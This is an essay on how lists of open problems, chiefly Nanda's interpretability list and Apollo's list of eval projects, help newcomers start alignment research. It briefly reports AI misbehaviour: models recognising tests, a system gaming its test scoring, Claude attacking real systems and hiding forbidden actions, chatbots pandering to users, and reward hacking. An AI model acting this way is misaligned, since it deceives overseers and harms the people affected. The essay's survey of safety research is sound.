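# Lists of open problems as a way into AI alignment research

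## What does a newcomer to alignment need from a list of open problems?

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Its researchers don't all accept one definition, as the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) notes. A common one covers an AI's goals, values and behaviour. In practice, most current work deals only with behaviour, because scientists still know little about what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any. This is the judgement in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

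A newcomer without a supervisor has to find a first project alone. Researchers in some parts of alignment publish lists of open problems for this purpose, while those in other parts publish very few. Four subfields illustrate the difference.

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network, the web of simple numerical units that underlies most modern AI. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse engineer the network's computations. A typical question is whether researchers can find the internal pattern that corresponds to deception in a model, and whether monitoring it catches more deception than reading the model's output. Casper and colleagues regard whether monitoring works better as unsettled.

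An evaluation, or eval, is a test that measures what an AI model can do or tends to do. One open question is how to get trustworthy results from a model that can recognise when it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models, has already run into this problem. Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked so often on being tested that Apollo could not treat its own results as reliable evidence of alignment.

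Robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving correctly on unusual or hostile inputs. The best-known hostile inputs are jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. One competition collected more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 commercial systems. Developers usually defend a model by training it on attacks they already know. What kind of training would also protect it against attacks that nobody has tried yet?

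Value specification is the problem of deciding what an AI should aim at and stating or teaching it correctly. This often means writing a reward function, which assigns a number to each step an agent takes. A reward function can easily reward the wrong behavior. If developers reward a chatbot for answers that users approve of, for example, it can learn to pander to users' opinions. One question in this subfield is what an assistant should treat as a user's real goal when the user's preferences are incomplete or change during the conversation.

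Engineers ask both "Did I build the system right?", which means whether it meets its specification, and "Did I build the right system?", which means whether the specification was any good. Much work in interpretability and robustness addresses the first question, so a beginner there can often borrow someone else's standard of success, but in value specification the standard itself is in dispute.

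### Narrow and ambitious aims

Researchers also differ in how much they want from an aligned system. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the two ends of the range in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. A system with the narrow aim learns the goals a person is pursuing now, such as booking an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing one bug without creating others. A system with the ambitious aim learns what the person wants over the very long run, well enough to carry on if the person died tomorrow. It might then spend months on things the person would never have chosen, because it judged that they served the person's deeper wishes better.

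Most current work sits near the narrow end. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a concept of alignment in which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Seth Herd argues that developers are in practice working towards instruction-following, whatever they may say about values. Iason Gabriel covers some of the middle ground in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), where he distinguishes instructions from intentions, preferences and values. He points out that a person can express an intention clearly and still be mistaken in it. Coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, is at the ambitious extreme. Under this proposal, a superintelligent system would work out what humanity would want if people were wiser,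 better informed and less confused, and had more time to think. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats the proposal as a forerunner.

Christiano grants that the ambitious aim is very hard. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and the system would also need answers about population ethics and technologies nobody has foreseen. He doubts that anyone knows how to do this even with unlimited computing power. But the narrow aim also has a serious weakness. A clever enough machine will make plans that no human would have thought of, and a system that only corrects errors people can recognise gives little help in judging those plans. Christiano replies that narrow goals cover more than they seem to. People already want to "remain in effective control of the AI systems I use", and a system that learned this goal well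 could leave the larger questions to them. He expects that systems able to learn narrow goals well would make controlling AI much simpler, even for superintelligent systems, though he adds that researchers do not yet understand very well how narrow learning relates to control.

A beginner will see the difference when someone has to judge the work. Anyone can check whether a bug is gone, but it is hard to check whether a system has captured what its user would want in fifty years. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) applies this point to the whole field, arguing that "human values" is too broad a target and that researchers should speak of alignment only relative to a target they have specified and could in principle test.

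### Lists, agendas and curricula

Newcomers encounter three kinds of document, and it is easy to expect the wrong thing from each. An open-problem list is a published collection of unsolved research questions, often with difficulty ratings, time estimates and starting materials. Neel Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is one example. A starter agenda describes directions that a research group wants others to pursue. These are usually broader than single problems, and the reader still has to define a specific project. A reading curriculum is an ordered set of readings and exercises that prepares someone to work in a subfield, but the reader may finish it without a project.

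A paper's title is a poor guide to the kind of list it contains. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) reviews what the whole subfield lacks: better concepts and methods, a clearer idea of how to apply them, and answers to some social questions around the work. It works more like a starter agenda. The research priorities of Casper and colleagues are broader still. One is to keep developing benchmarks, meaning standardised tests, that remain informative about the strongest models, which is work for a whole profession and has no endpoint.

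A beginner needs an entry problem, one they can start with modest preparation and finish, or visibly advance, in a few days to a few months.

### A test of concreteness, and a checklist

In 2023 agg, a user of the online forum LessWrong, asked for something close to what a newcomer needs, in a post titled *In your preferred area of AI alignment, what is the simplest concrete unsolved problem?* Ideally, weakening any condition of the "simplest" problem would turn it into a solved one. A problem is "concrete" if a neutral third party, given its statement and a proposed solution, could consistently determine whether the solution works, which rules out problems like "Explain some theory in a good way".

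One answer pointed to Nanda's list, though its writer admitted to not having looked at it closely. A commenter replied that Nanda seemed to mean something looser by "concrete". One of Nanda's suggestions is to look for interesting neurons in Neuroscope, a website for browsing the neurons of language models. Open-ended exploration like this can be a good way to learn, but it fails agg's test because two neutral judges could easily disagree about whether a neuron is interesting. The disagreement in the thread is real, though a single thread is little evidence about the state of the field.

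That test is also too weak in one respect. To illustrate "simplest", agg mentioned Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. As a concrete problem it is perfect: the statement fits on one line and mathematicians can check a proof. As a first project it would be a disaster, since generations of mathematicians tried it and failed. So agg's definition supplies three things a beginner needs (a statement, a test and a judge), and the beginner's own position adds three more:

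1. a clear statement of the problem
2. a test of success
3. starting materials, such as code, data, a model or a worked example
4. stated prerequisites
5. a time estimate
6. someone able to check the result

A problem is well-scoped when its statement, starting point and test of success are clear before work begins. The remaining parts concern how well the problem fits the person. All six come from reasoning about a beginner's situation, not from measuring beginners.

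Without a clear problem statement, a beginner has to define the problem first, which is the hardest part of the research, and may not notice doing so. Someone who sets out to "align a model with human values" has to choose whether the target is instructions, intentions, preferences or values, which Gabriel distinguishes, before running any experiments. Two people who start from the same sentence may end up with unrelated projects.

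If a problem is clearly stated but has no test of success, a newcomer can't tell when the work is finished. Someone searching for neurons can stop at the first striking pattern or go on for months, and the task gives no reason to prefer either.

Missing materials delay the start of a project and also slow learning. Beginners improve by trying something and learning whether it worked, and short cycles help most. Casper and colleagues warn that experiments on the data used in a model's initial training are expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. A newcomer who must first assemble a dataset and train a model on it may complete one or two cycles in a summer. With a small ready-made model and working code, the same person might complete several in a day.

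Prerequisites and time estimates help beginners work out why they are stuck. A beginner stuck in the third week can't tell whether the problem is hard for everyone or would have been easy after a month of linear algebra. Listing linear algebra as a prerequisite partly answers that question. A time estimate helps more, because being stuck after three weeks is ordinary in a three-month project but a reason to ask for help with a two-day exercise. Even an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two would be good enough for this purpose.

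Even when a problem has a test, a newcomer needs someone to check the result, because tests in alignment can mislead. Casper and colleagues mention a system that passed its programming tests by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring, without solving the intended problems. A beginner who saw only the score would report a success, while an experienced reader would ask how the system got it, just as Apollo asked whether Claude's good behaviour meant anything once Claude had recognised the test. At a university, a supervisor does this checking and can supply most of the other five parts in conversation. Someone working from a published list may have nobody to check their result or supply what the list leaves out.

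### Kuhn on puzzles

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that solvable problems matter a great deal to a science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he called most research in a mature field "normal science" and compared it to solving puzzles. Normal science depends on a paradigm, an achievement that the whole community recognises and that supplies model problems and solutions.

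A puzzle in his sense must have a solution. Pieces drawn at random from two mixed jigsaws may not have one, so they can't test anyone's skill. A puzzle also needs rules about what counts as solving it. A child can arrange jigsaw pieces into an attractive and original picture, but that doesn't solve the puzzle, because the pieces have to interlock without holes.

Kuhn's rules serve as a test of success, and confidence that a solution exists makes a time estimate possible. The paradigm also gives researchers material to start from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a model solution suggests new puzzles and ways to attack them, and it sets the standard by which scientists judge the next solution. Students in such a field learn from the same examples, and they can find out from a textbook where research begins. A field tends to gain specialist journals, societies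 and a place in the curriculum at about the same time as its first paradigm. From these, an outsider can see what the field's members work on and what they would accept as a result.

Kuhn saw fields without a paradigm very differently. Before Newton, students of light belonged to competing schools, and each writer felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations, responding to rival schools as much as to nature. Because people didn't agree on which facts mattered, they collected whatever was easy to find, and natural histories of heat put useful observations beside remarks on the warmth of dung heaps. Early accounts of electricity seldom mentioned that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after being drawn to it, because the effect seemed mechanical rather than electrical. Kuhn still called these people scientists and credited them with real discoveries, but they had no common stock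 of results to build on, and a student would have had to choose a school before choosing a problem.

In this book he generalised mainly from the physical sciences, and he admitted that his line between fields with and without paradigms was too schematic. The line can be hard to draw for interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports that people often call the field "pre-paradigmatic". Daniel Tan takes this view in *mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024), where he parodies a researcher who studies a quantity that rises with warmth and also when two gases mix. The researcher lacks the concept of entropy and concludes that the quantity must have several unrelated meanings.

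Lee Sharkey disagrees in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025). He argues that the field inherited its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience, where showing that a particular neuron takes part in an interesting representation already counts as a contribution. He allows that the field may well look pre-paradigmatic as a branch of machine learning. He also thinks it has entered a crisis, partly because it has no satisfactory definition of a "feature", one of its basic units. Both men could be partly right. In the meantime, a beginner can copy and extend a worked example that others accept as good research, even while senior people argue about what its terms mean.

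A field is legible when an outsider can readily see its content, importance and standards of success. Puzzles make the content and standards visible but are no guide to importance, so a problem can meet all six conditions on the checklist and still not be worth a newcomer's time. Kuhn acknowledged that pressing problems, such as finding a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, are often not puzzles because they may have no solution. He added that a paradigm can cut a community off from socially important problems that do not fit the puzzle form. The alignment writer Wei Dai has raised a related worry about legible and illegible problems in AI safety.

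## How do interpretability lists turn a subfield into first projects?

Neel Nanda began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in December 2022, as a series of posts on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. He wrote mainly for newcomers who wanted an idea of where to start. The field was very young, and Nanda thought people with little experience could make many discoveries in it. The research was also cheap, because a beginner could learn something new from a tiny model or from a larger one that somebody else had already trained and released.

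The problems fall into nine categories, each with its own post. Five categories each cover one kind of model: toy language models with one to four layers, real language models such as GPT-2 Small, image classifiers, agents that learn from rewards, and small networks that perform a single arithmetic or programming task. The other four cover how a network stores more concepts than it seems to have room for, how its internal mechanisms form during training, what its neurons represent, and which research techniques produce reliable results.

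Every post has the same four parts. The first is a motivation, where Nanda explains why the area matters and which problems excite him most. He thought someone could get a good overview of the field by reading only these openings. The second part gives tips, many of them practical, such as checking, before analysing a network, that the next smaller one can't do the same task. The third is a short section of resources, and the last lists the problems, each with a letter for its difficulty.

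| Rating | Nanda's description and time estimate | An example from the list |
|---|---|---|
| A | Good for beginners; a few days to two weeks, after learning the basics | How does a small network permute a list? |
| B | Approachable for beginners; at least several weeks | How does a language model know when to close a bracket in code? |
| C | Harder or vaguer; could fill an internship of two to three months | How does GPT remember some phone numbers? |
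| D | Ambitious, but only a rough idea; no estimate | Explore deep double descent (a network's test error can fall, rise and then fall again as it grows) |

Nanda called these ratings "very rough subjective guesses", especially the time estimates, and warned that every step of research takes longer than people expect. Some problems have a range, such as B–C, because they come in an easy and a hard version. He starred the problems he found exciting, purely by his own taste. The A and B problems and the shorter C problems are entry problems. D problems leave the scoping to readers, who are ill-equipped to do it at this stage. Nanda chose problems that were easy to make progress on and told readers that much other important work was less concrete.

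### The support around the list

A beginner with only a problem statement would soon be stuck, so Nanda added supporting material to the list. His guide *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* covers the baseline skills. A long explainer defines the jargon, which he advised people to keep open as they read. He also wrote TransformerLens, a software library that makes the basic operations on GPT-style models quick and easy. Some categories of problems come with worked notebooks whose code a beginner can copy.

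He tried to correct two beliefs he often saw in newcomers. Some thought they had to master a long series of skills before attempting any research. Others thought research should be easy, and took getting stuck as proof that they weren't cut out for it. He advised them to pick an exciting problem and be happy if learning a lot was the only result. By that standard, a first project can be successful even if the research fails, so the list is partly a set of exercises.

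Feedback from an experienced person was harder to supply. Nanda wrote that research skill is hard to gain without a mentor and that he could mentor only a limited number of people. He directed readers to two chat servers, one for mechanistic interpretability and one run by the open research group EleutherAI. He also suggested writing to PhD students, who often respond well.

One reader, Jay Bailey, wanted to see all the problems in one place and sort them by difficulty, so Bailey made the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*. It has a row for each problem, with columns for existing work and for people working on it. Bailey asked people to date their entries so that others could tell whether someone had expressed interest yesterday or two years ago. Another contributor, Kunvar, built a version with filters and a "help wanted" column for people who would like a collaborator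 or mentor. With these additions, a community could use one person's list as a rough noticeboard, though nobody on it is responsible for checking anyone's work.

### One beginner problem, worked through

In Problem 3.1, which is rated A, the beginner trains a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to sort a list of fixed length, and then works out how the trained network does it. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which here are single numbers and a few markers, and predicts what comes next. In Nanda's example, the network reads a start marker, the unsorted numbers 4 6 2 9 and a middle marker, and should then produce the sorted numbers 2 4 6 9, one at a time.

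The problem is clearly stated, and half of the test of success, checking the network's answers, is very strong. An ordinary program can sort a list, so the beginner can generate millions of examples with correct answers and score the network automatically, whereas nobody can write down the one correct next word for ordinary text. Nanda described problems like this one as "interpretability on easy mode", because the network is tiny, does only one thing, and has a task whose best solution the researcher already knows. The researcher still doesn't know what method the network has learned, and the project is to find it.

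During a four-day machine-learning bootcamp in January 2023, Qi and Zhong studied how a small transformer sorts lists, a project inspired by Nanda's list of open problems. Their network had one layer, about 15,000 adjustable numbers, and a single attention head, the component that lets a transformer draw on other positions in the sequence. Training took a few minutes on one data-centre chip, so a beginner with this setup can test more than one idea in a morning.

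In the simplest version, each list held ten different numbers between 0 and 14, and the network correctly sorted all 3,003 possible sets. After it writes 4, for example, the attention head ignores every number in the original list that is 4 or lower and gives the most weight to the smallest one left. That number then gets the highest score and becomes the next output.

Qi and Zhong supported this account with two calculations from the network's weights. The first showed how much attention each number receives, depending on which number was output last. Almost all of the attention went to numbers larger than the last output, and the nearer ones received more of it. The second showed how each number affects the output when the head attends to it, and each number mostly raised its own score. Together, these results amount to the method above.

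Qi and Zhong also found that the account fits badly when the next number should be exactly six higher than the last. In those cases, the head gives more attention to the number just written than to the correct one. Only nine of the possible sorted lists contain a gap that large, and the network did worst on one of them. They suspect that the network still gets these lists right because all nine were in its training data.

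Bailey's spreadsheet gives *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists* as the solution to problem 3.1. The paper describes the same mechanism in a network trained on lists without repeats. The pattern was clearest with one head, and adding heads led to more complicated methods. Two groups reported the same mechanism in separately trained networks, which gives a newcomer some reason to believe that the problem has a findable answer.

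#### When numbers repeat

The simple method fails on a list such as 4 4 7, because the network must write 4 twice and the head excludes it after the first time. On lists of ten numbers with repeats allowed, the network sorted 98.6% of random lists and 96.8% of a harder set. Qi and Zhong then trained a network that takes in the whole list at once and fills each position of the answer separately, without seeing what it wrote before. It made no mistakes in initial testing, but they found two failures in a million more tests. In one, the network put a 5 in its answer for a list containing a single 0 and seven 9s.

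The second network had found a different method, which they could write as a formula. Take a list of numbers a₀, a₁ and so on, and count positions in the sorted answer from zero. The number at position k is the x that makes this expression largest:

(k + 0.5)·x + Σ min(0, aᵢ − x)

The first term rises steadily as x grows. Each number in the sum contributes nothing until x passes it, then subtracts one from the total for every further step. The total therefore rises while k or fewer numbers lie below x and falls once k + 1 do, which happens exactly at the number that belongs in position k. For the list 3, 10 and position 0, the total rises until x is 3 and then falls. For position 1, it keeps rising after 3, more slowly, until x is 10.

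The parts of the formula correspond to parts of the network. Each number in the list contributes one piece of the sum, and attention to the start marker supplies the rising term by growing with position. However, the number 9 receives less attention than the formula suggests, and the first position in the answer seems to work differently.

The first network did worse even though it had the easier job, since its lists all had the same length and it could see its earlier outputs. Qi and Zhong think it learned a mixture of both methods, because picking the next larger number is easier to start learning and the network never fully stopped doing it. When they prevented it from using its earlier outputs, accuracy rose to 100%. That is decent evidence for the mixture, though they write that they are "not 100% sure" of it.

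#### The rest of the checklist

A finished result for problem 3.1 therefore consists of a trained network, its accuracy, the inputs on which it fails, a proposed method, and evidence from the weights that the network uses that method. Neutral judges could agree on the accuracy in seconds. They could probably agree on the method for lists without repeats, but they could still disagree about the mixture. So the accuracy half of the problem passes agg's proposed test of concreteness, and the method half comes close.

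A beginner can start from TransformerLens and Nanda's published analysis of a network that does modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). The prerequisites are in the general guide rather than beside the problem, so the beginner has to guess which ones the sorting problem needs. One pair's four days at a bootcamp fit the estimate of a few days to two weeks, but they presumably had some preparation and company, and one case doesn't show that the estimate is right for someone working alone.

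The list doesn't provide anyone to check the work. MatthewBaggins got outside opinions by entering the sorting project in a hackathon, where three raters placed it third for mechanistic interpretability, fifth for reproducibility and thirteenth for its relevance to the safety of machine learning. Three ratings are very few, but the gap between those ranks is what one would expect of an exercise that is excellent practice and has little direct bearing on dangerous systems. Nanda took a similar view of the algorithmic problems. They excited him less than some other categories, and he recommended them as a place to start.

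A toy task can also lead to more substantial research than its difficulty rating suggests. List sorting began as a beginner's exercise, and in 2024 it was the subject of a workshop paper at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The paper, *Structure Development in List Sorting Transformers* by Urdshals and Urdshals, followed a sorting network's attention heads through training and identified distinct stages. Late in training, heads began to specialise, for instance by dividing the range of numbers between them.

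### How the list aged

On 19 July 2024, Nanda added a note at the top of the list saying that he hoped it was still useful for historical reasons, but no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. He gave sparse autoencoders as an example of what the list was missing.

Researchers had found neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several unrelated concepts into the same neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate these concepts. It learns to rebuild the first network's internal activity from a large set of candidate features, only a few of which may be active at once. Researchers then study these features instead of the neurons, hoping that each has a single meaning.

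The list has a whole category on superposition, but many of its other problems involve studying individual neurons. The first is to reverse engineer a neuron in a one-layer model as far as possible. By 2024 this looked unpromising. In 2023 Anthropic had rated the interpretability of the neurons in a small one-layer model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14.

Apollo Research published a newer list of project ideas in the same year. Its interpretability team had finished several projects, brainstormed what to do next, and ended up with more ideas than it could pursue. The team called Nanda's list very useful to people entering the field, but thought that many of its ideas no longer reflected what some researchers considered the frontier. Nanda had started from what a beginner could manage. Apollo's ideas were left over from its own planning, so they are more current but less certain to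 be feasible for a newcomer.

### Sharkey et al. and the view from the field

The review by Sharkey et al. appeared in January 2025 with 29 authors, including Nanda. Apollo Research assembled it on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. It combines the views of people from 18 organisations, any of whom may disagree with parts of it. It best suits researchers and funders who want to know what the field should do next.

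The first of the review's three parts, on methods and foundations, covers sparse autoencoders and their limitations. One limitation is that their features never rebuild the network's activity perfectly. Six months after Nanda gave sparse autoencoders as his reason for retiring a list, the review listed open problems with them.

The review keeps only one of the six things on a beginner's checklist, the statement of the problem, and it states most problems at the scale of a research programme. It leaves out difficulty ratings, time estimates, prerequisites, starter code and any pointer to someone who might look at the result. A doctoral student could take a paragraph to a supervisor and come back with a project, but someone working alone would first have to invent an entry problem, with little help from the review. But the review does explain why each gap matters to the field, which a beginner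 can't learn from sorting lists.

### Changing priorities, and what they do to a list

In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced a larger change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Over the previous year they had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. They now preferred to work directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence, and to measure progress on proxy tasks (measurable stand-ins for the real goal). They called on other researchers, in universities as well as companies, to do the same.

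In a companion post, Google DeepMind recommends starting a focused project from a theory of change, an account of how the result would help, and an exploratory project in a setting that is likely to be useful regardless of the findings. Near-complete understanding of a network, the goal of problem 3.1, is no longer necessary. Nanda said in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that one influence on his thinking was an Anthropic study of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's awareness of being tested.

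Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. It had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) reported that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing a model's internal workings at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading a model's written reasoning may catch less than it used to. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and this behavior needs to be explained.

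These priorities would make success on a beginner's project easier to judge but the starting materials harder to get. Proxy tasks offer a better test of success than much of Nanda's list did, because a researcher can check whether a monitor catches more bad behaviour than a simpler method. But investigating why Claude attacked a real system requires access to its internal activity and to records of the incident, which outsiders rarely have. A newcomer can practise similar methods on models with public weights, but will have to find or build a case worth investigating.

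Problems that seem obsolete can also become relevant again. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the early evidence for superposition. Applying later improvements in network design to an old image model made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, with no change in its size or training data. Cammarata tentatively estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, have one main function when positive and negative activity are counted separately, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. If this holds up, the neuron problems that looked obsolete in 2024 are worth attempting again.

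Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis, and it has met some resistance. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the LessWrong user testingthewaters praises Goodfire's work but notes that outsiders can't tell whether it carries over to companies' unpublished designs. testingthewaters also recalls that people took up interpretability to anticipate behaviour nobody had seen yet. Sparse autoencoders are still in use. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new variant from researchers in the company's fellowship programme, who described the method as a valuable tool.

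A fixed list can't keep up with all this, but some parts stay useful longer than others. Sorting hasn't changed since 2022, so someone who solves problem 3.1 today will learn the same things about attention heads that Qi and Zhong learned. The time estimates are less reliable, because they date from a period when beginners wrote most of their own code, and Cammarata now talks of running experiments "at agentic scale", with AI agents doing much of the work. The list's value as a guide to the frontier expired first, after about nineteen months. That is ample time for a two-week exercise but uncomfortably short for someone who means to spend a year preparing.

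Newcomers may also not learn that a list is out of date. Nanda put his warning on the original posts, but the introduction to Bailey's spreadsheet had none in a copy from September 2025. Between August 2024 and May 2025, at least four more people signed up for problems in the spreadsheet. One of them chose five-digit addition and subtraction, next to a link to a 2023 explanation of how transformers add. That was a good choice for practice, since they could check their work against the existing answer, but someone hoping to contribute a new result would have needed information that wasn't in the spreadsheet.

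## What do the lists in evaluations and robustness ask a beginner to do?

In March 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, published *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals*, modelled on Nanda's list. It is a shared online document with more than 100 suggestions, which he collected over four months from more than 20 people, including academics, independent researchers, and staff at AI companies and government institutes.

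Hobbhahn wanted ideas that someone new to the field could carry out in a few days or weeks, as well as larger projects that could lead to academic papers, for example as a starting point for a PhD student. The list therefore mixes entry problems with projects that could take 18 months, and readers have to tell them apart by their labels. Most projects have a difficulty, a time estimate and a credit to whoever proposed the idea.

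Anyone may start on a project without asking permission. Readers can write to the people named in the document, though Hobbhahn warns that these people may not have time to answer. Readers can also leave a comment inviting others to contact them. Contributors also propose new projects in the comments, and Hobbhahn encouraged researchers to add follow-up questions from their finished work that they had no time to pursue. Such questions suit beginners because the finished project provides a method and often the code and data.

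An open document can also record what others have already done. One suggestion, to test whether an AI agent can earn money, has links beside it to two benchmarks that do this, one with freelance programming jobs and one with a small simulated business. Like Bailey's spreadsheet, these notes stay accurate only as long as people keep adding to them.

The five projects below show the range of work the lists suggest. The contributors rarely state a test of success, so the last column gives the one their instructions imply.

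| Project | Difficulty and time | What the beginner does | Implied test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a model's answers with its actions | Simple; 2–10 days | Turns survey questions into short scenes in which the model has to act | Whether the answers predict the actions |
| Improve an existing eval | Easy to medium; 2 days to 1 month | Finds flawed test items and writes better ones | The beginner judges the new version to be better |
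| Add error bars to benchmarks | Simple; 2–8 weeks | Calculates the uncertainty in published scores, starting with at least five evals | Others can repeat the calculation |
| Build a reliability eval | Medium; 2 weeks for a first version, or several months | Measures how consistently a system succeeds at the same task | Results of repeated runs |
| Verify a benchmark's quality | Medium to hard; 3–6 months | Repairs or removes questions that no model can answer | A capable person or model could score 100% |

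The shortest project, from Apollo, tests whether a model's survey answers match its behavior. A model may deny wanting power in a survey and still take more access than it needs for a task. The beginner rewrites one survey question as a scene by hand, writes a few more with a language model's help, and checks them all. A language model then uses these scenes as examples to convert the rest of the survey. Another model classifies what the tested model does in each scene. The beginner compares these classifications with the survey answers, both across the whole set and by running one matched question and scene 100 times. This is a forgiving first project because the beginner has a result to report whether or not the answers match the behavior.

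Other parts of the document are much less concrete. Hobbhahn notes that many ideas under "science of evals" are open questions with no project attached. One is what it would mean for a set of tests to cover 90% of the situations that matter. A newcomer who picks this question has to scope a project alone, as with Nanda's D problems.

### Improving an existing eval, step by step

The beginner starts by choosing a public benchmark and reading many of its items closely, noting everything wrong with them. Some items contain plain errors, such as a wrong answer in the key. Others measure the wrong thing. Suppose a benchmark tests whether a model panders to its users, and in one item a teacher who believes in homework asks whether homework is useful. If the model says yes, we can't tell whether it is pandering or would have said yes to anyone.

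Next, the beginner describes what a good item looks like and turns the description into a rubric from 1 to 10, with at least one example for each score. In the homework case, a pair of questions that are identical except for the user's opinion might score 10, because a change in the model's answer would suggest pandering. The single question might score 4.

A language model then scores every item in the benchmark against the rubric. The beginner reads some of the items with the best scores, some with the worst and some chosen at random, and checks whether the scores seem right. The random items matter because the scores can be right at the extremes but wrong in the middle, where most items may lie. If the scores look wrong, the beginner revises the rubric and runs the scoring again.

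Finally, a language model uses the beginner's description of a good item to write new ones. If the new benchmark seems better than the old one, the beginner can publish it and tell the people who made the original.

A beginner will learn quickly from this exercise how hard it is to write a fair question, because each round of scoring and checking can be short. But Hobbhahn says to repeat the process until the ratings seem right to the person doing it, and someone new to the field has little basis for that judgement. A language model that both scores the old items and writes the new ones could also have the same blind spot in both tasks. A beginner could check the results more strictly by mixing old and new items, hiding which are which, and asking two other people to rate them.

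The time estimate also depends heavily on the benchmark. Hobbhahn warns that a small team can spend months on a serious attempt to improve an agentic benchmark, in which the model uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps.

### Projects with a firmer test

Adding error bars is less exciting but easier to check, and it affects how people read a published ranking. Suppose a model answers 70% of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of those the designers could have asked, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 64% to 76%. A second model that scores 74% may be no better, although comparing the two models question by question could show whether it is, using the same data.

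Another suggestion is to port benchmarks into Inspect, a software library for running evaluations from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The document lists six benchmarks that Inspect lacked, with notes on who had already begun work on some of them. A beginner can test a port by comparing its scores with those of the original, which it should reproduce. Other researchers can also use the port, even if the beginner discovers nothing new.

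The reliability project comes from three researchers at Princeton. They point out that most evaluations measure whether a system can do a task, and few measure whether it does so every time. The difference is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance of success on one attempt, and suppose that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, which researchers write as pass@k, is

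1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The chance that all k attempts succeed, written pass^k, is

pᵏ

With p = 0.8 and five attempts, the first formula gives 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, and the second gives 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the same system can look almost perfect or quite poor. The first number is useful to a programmer who can run five versions of a program and keep one that works. A shop whose chatbot handles refunds needs the second, because each customer sees only one attempt and a wrong refund costs money.

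These formulas can't replace the experiment. A system that always solves four tasks out of five and always fails the fifth also averages 80%, but both measures stay at 80% however many times it attempts each task. Beginners must run each task many times to find out which kind of system they have.

They also need some care with small samples. Suppose a system succeeds in eight runs out of ten on one task, and a beginner wants to estimate its chance of succeeding five times in a row. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain no failure, which gives an estimate of 22%. This method is correct on average. Calculating 0.8⁵ instead gives 33%, and tends to overstate reliability when the success rate comes from a handful of runs.

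Building the scenarios is harder. The Princeton group suggests settings where consistency matters, such as customer service, and cites Tau-Bench, from the company Sierra, as a good example. The beginner still has to decide what counts as success when a customer asks for something the shop's rules only partly allow.

### Two earlier lists

Robustness had lists of problems well before interpretability or evaluations did, although their writers had a wider subject in mind. In 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers didn't intend. They illustrated each one with an imaginary cleaning robot:

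- **Avoiding negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean.
- **Avoiding reward hacking.** The robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** People can't check every decision about what to throw away, and the robot must still treat a lost phone differently from a sweet wrapper.
- **Safe exploration.** While trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
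- **Robustness to distributional shift.** Habits that the robot learned in an office are dangerous in a factory.

Only the last is a robustness problem in the usual sense. The first two arise when designers give the robot the wrong objective, so they are value specification problems.

Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that researchers could test on existing systems, at a time when much public discussion of AI accidents concerned superintelligent machines. They suggested first experiments, such as one for side effects in which an agent in a toy world has to move a block past several vases. The vases are in different places each round, so the agent can't just memorise a safe route. The experiment tests whether the agent learns to avoid the vases without being told to. A student who can program a simple game could build this and count the broken vases.

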